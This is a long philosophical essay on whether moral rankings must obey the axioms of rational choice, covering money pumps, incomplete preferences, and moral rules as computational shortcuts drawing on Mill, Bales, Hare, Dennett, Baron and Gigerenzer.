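Real money pumps are probably rare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the idea that AI systems should satisfy people's preferences, mentions an argument that competitive markets eliminate traders who profit from such loops. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. That seems right. A ranking that gives someone a reason to pay for what she already has seems defective, even if people rarely lose money this way.

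Some loops disappear when we describe the options properly, as happened with the guest and the cake. One person prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. If cowardice is part of the outcome, staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and there need not be a loop. Gustafsson allows a distinction like this only where it is rational to care about the difference, since otherwise anyone could explain away any loop. So we can't tell whether a moral ranking has a loop without first judging which differences are worth caring about.

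### Gaps in a ranking

Completeness is harder to defend. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in Lederman 2023).

Suppose a donor can either teach 1,000 people to read or help 100 people reach the age of sixty. She thinks hard about it and finds neither option better. If she considered them equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better option, just as adding a dollar to one of two piles of ten dollars makes that pile worth more. But she still doesn't think that teaching 1,001 people to read is better than helping the 100. So her ranking is incomplete, because it places neither of the original options above the other and doesn't treat them as equal.

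This is the small-improvement argument, which philosophers associate with Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang. In Raz's best-known case, someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and a slightly higher salary for the lawyer needn't make law the better choice. The conclusion is that the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between objectives. Caring about two different things is therefore not enough to make options incommensurable. The donor would obviously rather help 100 people reach sixty than teach ten people to read, even though literacy and long life are still different goals.

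The donor has a gap in her preferences only if she would compare the options and still not rank either at least as high as the other. Not having compared them yet is not enough. Gustafsson likens a person with complete preferences to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing all the answers in advance.

Her hesitation might instead mean that she doesn't know which programme is better. This is plausible when the facts are unclear, but less so when she knows exactly what each programme would do. Or her preferences might be indeterminate, with no fact about which complete ranking is hers. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) treats incompleteness and indeterminacy as the two standard interpretations of the career case.

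The gap remains even though she has to choose something. She may pick the literacy programme on Monday and the health programme on Tuesday without thinking them equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that forcing people to state a preference between incomparable options can make a fully rational person look only partly rational.

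### Do gaps cost anything?

Chang suggested a money pump for preferences with gaps. The donor starts with the programme that teaches 1,001 people to read. Someone offers to swap it for helping 100 people live to sixty. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. He then offers to swap that for teaching 1,000 people to read, and again she has no preference and may accept. If she does, one fewer person learns to read than under the original programme, and nobody has gained anything.

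Unlike the professor's preferences, hers don't push her to make both swaps. To prevent the loss, Thornley proposes a rule against choosing any option worse than one you have already turned down. Once she has given up 1,001 readers for the health programme, she won't swap it for 1,000 readers. Following the rule doesn't go against her preferences, because she had no preference between the health programme and 1,000 readers.

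This holds more generally if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. She will turn down an option only if she could later get something no worse, so she always has an acceptable choice left.

Gustafsson has a cleverer pump, which is meant to force the loss. The donor again starts with 1,001 readers, and faces up to four offers. If she accepts one, the offers end:

1. Teach 1,000 people to read.
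2. Teach 999 people to read.
3. Help 100 people reach sixty.
4. Help 99 people reach sixty.

If she reaches the fourth offer, she has no preference between helping 99 people and keeping her 1,001 readers, so she might do either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks helping 99 people instead of 100, and can't lead to anything she prefers to helping 100. If she is cautious, she accepts the third offer. Refusing the second offer would then lead to helping 100 people, and she has no preference between that and having 999 readers, so again she might do either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with 999 readers instead of 1,000, and can't lead to anything she prefers to having 1,000. So she accepts the first offer and ends up with 1,000 readers, when she could have kept all 1,001 by refusing every offer.

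Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. After turning down the chance to help 100 people, she won't accept helping 99, and after turning down 1,000 readers, she won't accept 999. She can safely refuse the first offer, because she will end up with either 1,001 readers or the full health programme.

Gustafsson anticipates such replies. He assumes that only the options still open can affect what it is rational to choose, and by the fourth offer the chance to help 100 people is gone. He accepts that an obligation to stick to one's plans unless one prefers to depart from them would block his argument for completeness. But he can't see what would be irrational about departing from a plan when one has no preference either way.

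He may be right that the donor isn't obliged to follow such a rule. But to show that gaps need not leave her worse off, it is enough that she can follow it without losing anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and think the rule casts doubt on Gustafsson's assumption. Looking back is also normal in ethics, where people take account of promises, debts and past wrongs.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves more generally that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid accepting sure losses or missing sure gains. The agent does this by choosing only among acceptable plans that no other acceptable plan has previously beaten. The proof also covers choices under uncertainty. It doesn't require full transitivity, but it assumes that no loop of preferences contains a strict preference.

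However, Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences could do better, even by those original preferences, if it committed in advance to filling some of the gaps. A related worry is that a rule about past choices implicitly fills the gaps, so that the agent ends up behaving as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Unforeseen options can fill some gaps, but Petersen proves that, in cases without chance events, others always remain.

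### Several utility functions instead of one

If the donor's ranking has gaps but no loops, we can still represent it with numbers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that many decision theorists think a rational person's ranking can have gaps, as long as they could be filled without contradiction. There may be many ways to fill them, each with its own utility function. The donor prefers one option to another only if all of these functions rank the first option higher.

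Suppose she is sure that helping one person reach sixty is worth between 5 and 20 new readers, but can't narrow it down further. The table shows the value of each option, in readers, at both ends of that range.

| | One person reaching sixty = 5 readers | One person reaching sixty = 20 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Teach 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Teach 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Help 100 reach sixty | 500 | 2,000 |
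| Teach 501 and help 50 reach sixty | 751 | 1,501 |
| Toss a coin between teaching 1,000 and helping 100 | 750 | 1,500 |

Teaching 1,001 beats teaching 1,000 in both columns, so she prefers it. Each of these beats helping 100 people in one column but not the other, so she has no preference between helping 100 people and either teaching option, as the small-improvement argument suggests. The limits of 5 and 20 may be no easier to justify than a single exchange rate, but she doesn't have to pretend to know the exact rate.

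*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) derives a family of utility functions, in general an infinite one, for incomplete preferences in a setting based on quantum theory. It also notes that giving up completeness means losing a single function for comparing actions. Real people's preferences may not fit a family of functions either, because such a family can't represent a loop of strict preferences. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found gaps and loops together in experimental data on choice under uncertainty, while existing theories usually allow only one or the other.

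The last two rows of the table show a more serious difficulty. The mixed programme beats the coin toss by one reader whatever the exchange rate, so the donor should prefer it. But she doesn't prefer it to either of the coin toss's two possible outcomes, teaching 1,000 or helping 100. With a single utility function, she would have to prefer it to at least one of them, because the coin toss's utility is the average of theirs and can't be lower than both.

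In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) turn a conflict of this kind into a general argument against incomparable values. They prove that, given some plausible background assumptions, two principles conflict if values are incomparable. Under the first, one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Under the second, a gamble is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

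This is a stronger objection to gaps than the money pumps, because a rule about past choices doesn't answer it. But it doesn't show that the donor loses anything. She has to give up a principle that sounds obvious, though the mixed programme is at least a sensible way to hedge when she can't decide how much a longer life is worth. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2024) responds to another such puzzle by developing a theory of choice for people with incomplete preferences, and asks whether the puzzle shows that rationality requires completeness.

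### Certainty, fairness and absolute rules

Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they fail if completeness does. That is true of the full axioms, but Gustafsson's arguments for some weaker requirements, which rule out loops of strict preference and the most blatant breaches of independence, don't assume completeness.

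A health minister might follow the rule "if you can save people for certain, do so; otherwise save as many as possible on average". She prefers saving 1,000 people for certain to an even chance of saving 3,000. But she prefers a one-third chance of saving 3,000 to a two-thirds chance of saving 1,000, because neither option is certain and the first saves more people on average. These preferences violate independence, and match a pair of preferences that Gustafsson describes in millions of dollars.

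Now suppose she is funding a drug with a two-thirds chance of passing its safety trial. If it passes, it has an even chance of saving 3,000 people, so its overall chance of saving them is one-third. A rival company tells her that, if the drug passes, she can swap it for a treatment that will certainly save 1,000. She knows that she would follow her rule and accept. The offer therefore turns her one-third chance of saving 3,000 into a two-thirds chance of saving 1,000, which she likes less. She would pay the company to withdraw the offer, even though she could turn it down for free.

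Resolving to ignore the offer would work, but the minister would then have to break her own rule when the offer came, which the donor with gaps never had to do. So her rule can cost her money that she would rather spend on patients.

Suppose two patients have equal claims to a kidney, and a hospital thinks it fairer, and so better, to toss a coin than simply to pick one of them. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar case in 1967. Independence seems to forbid this preference, because if it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, a gamble between them should be equally good too. If the hospital considered only the options still open, it would want to toss again as soon as the first patient won. In practice it treats the first toss as binding, and nobody loses anything by this. Alternatively, if we count "won a fair toss" as part of the outcome, the hospital doesn't violate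 independence.

Absolute rules with lexical priority violate continuity, but even Gustafsson claims to have only "almost" a money pump against them. Someone who puts avoiding killing above all else would pay a fixed sum, say $100, to remove any risk of killing somebody, however tiny. She gives up $100 worth of other things she cares about, but she gets a slightly lower risk of killing, so by her own ranking she hasn't lost.

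### Can morality require irrationality?

Some philosophers and economists argue more directly that moral rankings must obey the axioms, because the axioms are requirements of rationality and morality can't require anyone to be irrational. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued for utilitarianism on the assumption that moral preferences satisfy the axioms.

Portmore defends the premise about morality in *Consequentialism and Moral Rationalism*, where he makes a presumptive case that morality can require only what a person has decisive reason to do, all things considered. He uses this premise to argue that utilitarianism demands too much. The premise is controversial, and *Supremacy reorganized* argues that the defences of it either don't show that immorality is never rationally justified or end up "simply pounding the table".

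Even if we accept that premise, the argument assumes that rationality requires the axioms, which is the point in dispute. The donor has no decisive reason to choose either programme, so Portmore's principle leaves her free to choose either, and morality isn't requiring anything irrational of her. Loops are more of a problem, because a morality that required choosing full over associate, associate over assistant, and assistant over full would require the professor to pay $20 for the contract she already had. That is a good reason to reject such a morality, but it comes from the money pump, and the claim that morality can't require irrationality adds little to it.

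Obeying the axioms can make an agent worse at pursuing what it cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a result by Camara (2022) that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can work out in a reasonable time which choices would both maximise the function and satisfy the axioms. An agent with such a function can maximise it approximately and sometimes be inconsistent, or it can insist on consistency, in which case it may have to follow a simpler utility function that isn't close to what it originally cared about.

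## Are moral rules shortcuts to a calculation of value?

Consequentialists have long held that value determines what is right, but that people need rules to find it because nobody can calculate the best act every time. Nineteenth-century critics of utilitarianism objected that there is no time before acting to work out how each option would affect everyone's happiness. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill replied by comparing moral rules to the Nautical Almanac, an annual book of tables giving the positions of the sun, moon, planets and major stars. Sailors need astronomy to navigate, but "being rational creatures, they go to sea with it ready calculated", Mill wrote. He thought people likewise go through life with the common questions of right and wrong already settled.

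### What makes an act right, and how to choose

In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales distinguished a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. Critics of act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the happiness it produces, had argued that the theory must be wrong because people who tried to apply it would run out of time or miscalculate. Bales answered that this is only an objection to using the theory as a decision procedure. The act that produces the most happiness could still be the right one, even if people would find it more often by some other method.

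Suppose the hospital with one kidney believes the right patient is whoever would gain the most years of life. It might still tell its doctors to use the tally if the tally is harder to manipulate and does better over many cases than the doctors' own estimates. The doctors use the tally and give the kidney to patient B, who would gain 8 years, instead of patient A, who would gain 12. On Bales's view, they used the right procedure but chose the wrong patient.

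R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to decide which principles to teach and what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an "archangel" with complete knowledge and no bias, who would need only the critical level, and a "prole" who could think only at the intuitive level. Real people need both levels, but Hare didn't want them to start calculating whenever a lie looked useful, because someone under pressure is likely to overestimate the benefits of a lie that suits him.

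Rule consequentialism, by contrast, holds that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results overall, so the rules themselves determine what is right. For Bales, an act can be wrong even if it follows the most useful rule.

### An almanac that nobody has calculated

In *The Moral First Aid Manual*, a lecture on moral decisions under time pressure, Dennett (1986) gives three reasons why Mill's comparison is misleading. No ethical theory has the near-universal acceptance that astronomy has. Ethics also lacks a workable method of calculation like those navigators use. And nobody has derived everyday moral rules from utilitarianism the way astronomers calculated the almanac. The nearest thing to an exception he mentions is Robert Axelrod's work on tit-for-tat, the rule of cooperating at first and then copying the other person's last move. Axelrod showed that this rule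 does well, but only under conditions that don't always hold.

Dennett thinks weather forecasting is a better comparison. In his example, forecasters have a perfect program that takes a month to work out tomorrow's weather, so they never use it. Instead, they look at the maps, apply their favourite sayings about red skies and aching joints, and take a vote. Their record may be good, but the program didn't contribute to it.

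He also doubts that the calculation ever ends. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Seven years later, he could not say whether the meltdown had been good or bad, because that depended on effects still unfolding. A chess program also has a limit on how many moves it looks ahead, but a chess game ends, and checkmate settles which earlier moves were good.

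This is a serious problem for Mill, who needed someone to have done the calculation. Bales needs only that some act is the best, even if no one can identify it. But a consequentialist who recommends ordinary moral rules because they usually lead to the best act needs evidence that they do. That evidence will be hard to find if we can't tell, seven years later, whether a meltdown was good or bad.

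### A quarter of a million applicants

Dennett illustrates deciding under time pressure with a philosophy department that has agreed to award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country. It receives 250,000 valid applications, each with a long dossier, samples of written work and testimonials. Every applicant has a right to equal consideration. But spending ten minutes on each dossier would take one person about 21 years of full-time work, and hiring enough readers would bankrupt the fund.

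When he put the problem to colleagues, they tended to settle on much the same plan. The department first eliminates applicants by a few crude, easily checked criteria, such as grades, the number of philosophy courses taken and the weight of the dossier. It then holds a lottery to cut the rest to 50 or 100, and a committee reads those dossiers and votes. This plan is very unlikely to find the best candidate, and some losers could probably convince a jury that they were better than the winner. The department might still be right to think it could have made no better decision at the time.

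The department has all the information it needs in the dossiers, but not the time to read them. It has the same problem on a smaller scale when it meets to choose a plan. The members have more suggestions than they can discuss in two hours, so the chair ignores some, picks out a few points that seem important and calls a vote. Dennett believes all real decisions have this structure, including those a person makes alone in a few seconds.

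Such decisions need something to end the discussion, because any reason can be met with a demand for a further reason. He calls these "conversation-stoppers", such as "But that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise". A conversation-stopper has to appeal to reasonable people while discouraging them from asking for further reasons. It won't always give the best answer and may not survive long scrutiny, but no rule should be permanently beyond question. He grants that Bentham may have been right to dismiss natural rights as "nonsense upon stilts", but suggests that they are good nonsense, because they usually withstand questioning long enough to settle the matter.

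Sometimes more thought makes things worse. Dennett takes an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems obviously right until one of them wonders whether the others are equally sure. If each of the other 19 has a 12% chance of pushing, the chance that they all hold back is only about 9%, so holding back is worth $88 on average and pushing is worth $100. Each person can work this out and expect the others to do the same, which gives them all more reason to push, whereas twenty people who refused to think about it would each get $1,000.

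Hare could accept nearly all of this, since an archangel choosing principles for proles would want the proles not to question some of them. Dennett, unlike Hare, expects no archangel. He thinks people should keep rules because they work somewhat, while having none doesn't work at all. That is a good argument for having some rules, but it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

### When moral intuitions misfire

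The psychologist Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, is more critical of ordinary moral rules. He thinks moral intuitions often come from heuristics that are usually good but that people apply where they don't fit. He separates normative principles, which give the ultimate justification, from prescriptive principles, which are practical guides. This distinction, which is close to Bales's, lets him recommend a heuristic in general and still call a particular result a mistake.

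His main example is vaccination. Ritov and Baron (1990, *Reluctance to vaccinate*) asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Subjects gave the highest death rate from the vaccine that they would accept. A parent who only wanted the child to survive would accept anything below 10 in 10,000. Most subjects answered well below 9, and those who showed this reluctance had an average limit of about 5. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 children in 10,000, leaving the child with a risk of 10 in 10,000 instead of 6.

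Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) studied real decisions in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*. They mailed surveys to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against whooping cough vaccination, asking what the subscribers believed about the vaccine and whether they had vaccinated their own children. Baron cites both studies as evidence that some people are reluctant to vaccinate even when doing so would substantially reduce the overall chance of harm.

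The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument in *Moral Heuristics* (2005). He discusses an experiment in which people chose between two cars. With the first car's airbag, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill the driver. Most people chose the first car, which nearly doubled their risk of death. Sunstein suggests that they were applying a sensible rule against betrayals of trust to a device meant to protect them.

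Calling these choices mistakes requires a standard. Baron derives his by asking which norms people would endorse if they put aside all their existing moral beliefs and kept only their own goals and their concern for other people's. He concludes that they would endorse the norms that best satisfy those goals. But someone who thinks it is worse to kill than to let die has no obvious reason to put that belief aside, and survey results can't show that she should.

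Even so, vaccination is a difficult case for her. People usually defend the distinction between killing and letting die by saying that nobody may sacrifice one person to save another, but here the same child faces the risks of both the vaccine and the disease. Ritov and Baron also found that subjects were even more reluctant to vaccinate if they heard that only children in a certain risk group could die from the vaccine, although the overall risk was the same and no test could identify the group. The subjects weren't just assuming that their own child belonged to the group. Hearing about a risk group for the disease made no difference. It is hard to think of a moral principle that would explain this pattern, so a misapplied heuristic seems likely. This doesn't show that every intuition that conflicts with a calculation is a misapplied heuristic.

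### A model of limited moral reasoning

The mathematical model in *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) goes further and treats whole ethical theories as shortcuts. It represents a moral problem as a network of people, or other beings that matter morally, with links between those who affect each other. A welfare function scores the state of the network at each time step. The true value of an act is the sum of these scores over the whole future, with later steps counting for less.

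An agent with unlimited resources would choose the act with the highest true value. A real agent has to simplify in two ways. She can lump people into groups, which reduces the *breadth* of her reasoning, defined as the number of groups plus the number of links between them. She can also stop tracing consequences after a certain number of steps, called the *depth*. Her *regret* is the true value of the best act minus the true value of the act she chooses.

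Breadth and depth compete for the same resources. In the authors' simplified version, reasoning with breadth b and depth H costs

αb + βbHᵖ

where α, β and p are constants and the total can't exceed the agent's budget. If all three constants are 1 and the budget is 120, she can follow a network of breadth 10 for 11 steps, one of breadth 30 for 3 steps, or one of breadth 60 for a single step.

The worked example is about moderating an online community with two extremists, two moderates and one "connector", through whom the extremists influence the moderates. Sanctioning someone immediately makes that person less polarised but creates resentment, which spreads through the network and fades slowly. The scores measure polarisation and disagreement, so they are all negative and the best option is the one closest to zero.

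| Steps considered | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead also sanctions the connector, because this quickly cuts off the extremists. Over time, the connector's resentment spreads to everybody and the policy does more harm than good. The short-sighted choice has a regret of about 0.32. A moderator who treats the extremists and the connector as one group has the same regret however far ahead she looks, because she can't sanction one without the other.

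Kanwal and colleagues then place familiar theories on this map, in what they admit are caricatures. Utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth. Contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object to an act, consider a few people in great depth. Rule-followers save effort by never examining acts the rules forbid, and virtuous people rely on trained habits and don't look ahead at all. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree because one considers more people and the other considers later consequences.

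This is a plausible explanation of some disagreements. But the model assumes a fixed objective, and moral progress in the model means doing better by that objective with the same resources. If a rule forbids the act with the highest true value, anyone who follows the rule has some regret by definition. The model leaves no room for the rule to be right and the welfare function wrong. A Kantian would not accept that she is approximating the function. So the model can show how moral rules could be shortcuts to a calculation of value, but it can't be evidence that they are.

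It also assumes that the agent knows exactly how people affect each other and how much each state is worth, so her only problem is the amount of computation. Gigerenzer's main objection to maximising concerns cases where she has to estimate these things.

### Small worlds and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to develop modern decision theory, distinguished "small worlds" from larger ones. In a small world, the agent knows every option, every possible consequence and all the probabilities. The economist Gary Becker was roughly in this position when he was late for an exam and had to decide whether to park illegally. He weighed the chance and size of a fine against the price of a car park, and parked on the street.

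Gigerenzer argues that most moral choices are made in large worlds, where some options and consequences are unknown and the probabilities are guesses, so nobody can prove that an act is the best one. People can still write down numbers, but the numbers may only express what they already believed. Pascal's calculation favours believing in God, and atheists have reached the opposite conclusion by putting different probabilities and values into the same formula. Savage himself suggested using heuristics in large worlds instead of maximising. One such heuristic is to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad.

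In *The Costs and Benefits of Calculation and Moral Rules* (2010), the psychologists Will Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels similarly argue that weighing costs and benefits is clearly better than following a rule only in the narrow range of cases where people can foresee the consequences without ambiguity. Researchers who run moral experiments often treat such weighing as the correct method and rule-following as a bias. An experimenter can stipulate that pushing a man off a bridge will certainly save five others, but someone on a real bridge would have to wonder whether it would work, whether the five might escape anyway and whether she had misunderstood the situation. A firm rule against killing may well have better results in such conditions, even if it gives the worse result in the experimenter's story.

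A consequentialist could accept this and still treat maximising as an ideal, believing that people do better the closer they come to a full calculation. Gigerenzer objects that this view conflicts with the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. They proved that when the best outcome requires several conditions and one can't be met, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy, and meeting more of them can make things worse.

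Suppose a charity has to choose between two projects. Project A has benefits worth 10 and harmful side effects worth 9, while project B has benefits worth 5 and no side effects. With full information, the charity would choose B and do 5 units of good. If it knows nothing about either project and tosses a coin, it will do 3 on average. If it knows the benefits but not the side effects, it will choose A and do only 1. In this case, calculating with only half the relevant information does less good than choosing at random.

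This is a good reason not to assume that a partial calculation beats a simple rule. But it doesn't show that a partial calculation is usually worse, since the charity would have done well if the side effects had been small. It also doesn't undermine value as a criterion of rightness, because we can say that the charity did worse with half the information only by comparing the good each choice does.

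### How ignoring information can improve accuracy

Many people assume that a heuristic saves effort at the cost of some accuracy. Gigerenzer argues that a heuristic can be better on both counts, and he explains this with a standard result in statistics. If we measure errors by their squares, the average error of a method of prediction has three parts:

average error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method's average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the method used a different sample of data. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

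Suppose a charity wants to predict how many lives a new clinic will save in a year, and the true average is 10. A small trial gives an estimate that is correct on average but typically off by about 6 in either direction, so its variance is 36. The charity's rule of thumb is to ignore the trial and assume 12 lives for every clinic, which has a bias of 2 but no variance. Variation between good and bad years adds noise with a variance of 9 to the error of both predictions.

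| Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from one trial | 0 | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Assume 12 lives | 4 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Average of 18 trials | 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

The rule of thumb is far more accurate than a single trial, although it doesn't use the only evidence about this particular clinic. With more than nine trials, the estimate is more accurate than the rule. The rule also works only if its assumption is roughly right. If the charity assumed 20 lives for every clinic, the squared bias would be 100 and even one trial would be more accurate.

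Gigerenzer's best-known case is investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method for choosing the best mix of investments from their average returns, how much each one varies, and how they move together. When he invested for his own retirement, he divided his money equally. With 50 investments, his method needs estimates of 50 average returns and 1,275 measures of how the returns vary, separately and together. An equal split needs no estimates, so it has no variance in the statistical sense, meaning that it doesn't change with the sample of data.

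In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the equal split with 14 optimising methods on seven sets of financial data and found that none was consistently better. They calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 250 years of data to beat an equal split among 25 investments, and about 500 years for 50. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington objected that the optimised portfolios had relied on short samples to estimate returns. In their paper *In Defense of Optimization* (2010), optimising did better than an equal split when they used longer samples or even simple, plausible assumptions. That fits the formula, which implies that the better method depends on how good the estimates are.

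Gigerenzer also notes that managers at airlines and clothing companies often assume that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months won't come back. This rule has predicted customers' behaviour more accurately than a complex statistical model that uses more information.

### Does the result carry over to ethics?

Investors broadly agree on what counts as doing well, and a clinic saves a definite number of lives. A moral rule may have no such measure of success. If people disagree about how bad it is to lie to a dying patient, for example, there is no agreed true value against which to measure a rule's bias, so nobody can show that the rule is more or less accurate than a calculation.

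Variance is easier to measure, because it doesn't require knowing the truth. A hospital could ask ten committees to score the same two patients and see how much their scores differ. If they differ a lot, the hospital has reason to distrust the scoring. But this wouldn't show that a simple rule was closer to being right, because a rule can have no variance and still be wrong, such as one that gives kidneys to patients in alphabetical order.

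The results carry over best when people share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it. Gigerenzer discusses parents who want to give each of their children the same amount of time. Dividing every day equally works with two children but not with three. Suppose three children are born four years apart and each lives at home for 16 years. The oldest has the parents to herself for four years, then shares them with one other child for four and with two others for eight. That adds up to about 8.7 years of their time. The youngest gets the same amount, but the middle child is never alone with them and gets about 6.7 years.

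The parents have failed if their goal was equal time over the whole of childhood, but they have succeeded if they thought fairness simply meant treating the children equally each day. So before we can say that a moral rule works badly, we need to know whether people follow it to achieve something else or value what it requires for its own sake, which we can't learn from statistics about prediction.

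Gigerenzer's findings challenge maximising as a decision procedure, though he presents them as a challenge to the idea that maximising can define how people ought to behave. An equal split counts as better than Markowitz's method only because it gives investors better results, so the comparison relies on a measure of value, as Bales would expect. Since Gigerenzer leaves the choice of moral goals to others, a consequentialist can accept all his evidence.

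She has to give up the assumption that a rule is an inferior substitute that people should drop whenever they have time to calculate. Sailors with a spare afternoon and good instruments could check the almanac and get the same answer. But in a large world, extra time might only let someone add more bad estimates.

### One thought too many

A rule could lead to the right acts while giving people the wrong reasons for them. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams describes a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A philosopher might defend him for saving her by pointing out that saving one's wife is permissible in such situations. Williams replies that if the man himself needed this justification, he would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that his only thought would be that she was his wife.

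Consequentialists usually answer by distinguishing a criterion of right action from a procedure for deciding what to do. People who love their families without calculating probably make the world happier than people who don't, so a utilitarian can tell the husband not to have the extra thought. Peter Railton developed this reply in 1984 by describing a "sophisticated consequentialist", who acts from love or friendship but would live differently if he came to believe that his way of life did more harm than good.

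This explains fairly well what the husband should think at the time, but less convincingly what he should think a week later. If he then concludes that saving his wife was right because marriages like his tend to increase total happiness, many people will feel that he has given the wrong reason, even though the thought can no longer slow him down. A consequentialist has to say that this feeling is itself an attitude people are better off having. That may be true, but it would be odd for the husband to believe this about his own marriage.

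Williams also saw a political problem. If a theory works best when most people don't believe it, those who do have a reason to keep it from the rest, like colonial officials who think they know what is good for the population. He called this "Government House utilitarianism". Dennett shares his dislike of it but warns that we may be lucky to find any fully open and rational way of becoming the people we would like to be. Hare's theory avoids a separate ruling class because each person thinks at both levels. But someone who knows that her rule against lying is only a useful habit may find it harder to keep when a lie looks safe and profitable.

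### Deciding how to decide

Anyone who chooses by rules also has to choose the rules, which can start a regress. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of deciding how much to save for retirement. Thinking about it takes effort, so you might first decide which method to use. Choosing a method takes effort too, so you might first decide how to choose a method, and so on without end. Each further step is harder than the last and soon brings little benefit.

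Herbert Simon held that behaviour is "procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Some theorists have applied this idea to the regress of deliberating about how to deliberate, looking for a point at which further levels no longer change the result. Thorstad objects that the idea gives a good method too much power to justify its results. Suppose someone books the first hotel room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, and has three stars and breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Her method may have been sensible, since comparing every hotel would have taken all evening. But if she saw the two rooms side by side, she would probably change her booking, which suggests that she doesn't regard her choice as the right one.

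Another reply lowers the standard for acts. Michael Slote argued that an act can be right if its results are good enough, even if they are not the best. Thorstad thinks this permits too much. On Slote's view, a woman selling her house may refuse a higher price that would involve no extra time or risk, although she could at least give the extra money to charity.

Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately, by whether something better was available. The time spent thinking counts when we judge the method, but not when we judge the hotel room. The regress is harmless because people don't have to solve all the levels together, and most can deliberately control only the first few. This extends Bales's distinction between acts and methods to methods of choosing methods.

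People often don't choose their methods deliberately. Gigerenzer cites research that models the choice of heuristic as learning, in which people come to rely on whatever has worked for them before. That explains how the regress stops in practice, but it works better for choosing hotels than for making moral decisions. A traveller soon finds out that her room is noisy, whereas a liar may find out that nobody caught him without learning whether he was right to lie.

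The separation of levels also leads to some harsh verdicts. Thorstad describes a mother who is so busy working out how to pay for food, school and electricity that she borrows more than she can repay, and her family loses its home. He thinks she divided her attention sensibly but still acted irrationally, and that her family can blame her for taking the loan. She does seem to have divided her attention sensibly, and the loan was clearly a mistake. But if she was thinking as well as anyone could in her position, it is hard to see what her family could blame her for.

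## Can a procedure settle what is right, and not only help to find it?

Mill, Bales and Hare think a good procedure helps people find the right act, but something else makes the act right. Other philosophers make the stronger claim that, for at least some questions, an answer is right because the right procedure yields it. The procedure is then the criterion of rightness, so anyone who follows it perfectly gets the right answer.

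### A cake, a trial and a series of bets

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) explains the difference with three examples. In the first, several people want to divide a cake equally, so one of them cuts it and takes the last piece. If he can cut accurately and wants as much cake as possible, he will make the pieces equal. Everyone knows beforehand what a fair division is, and the procedure is sure to produce it. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice and thinks it is rare in practice.

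A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but no rules of evidence can guarantee this. A court can do everything properly and still convict an innocent person.

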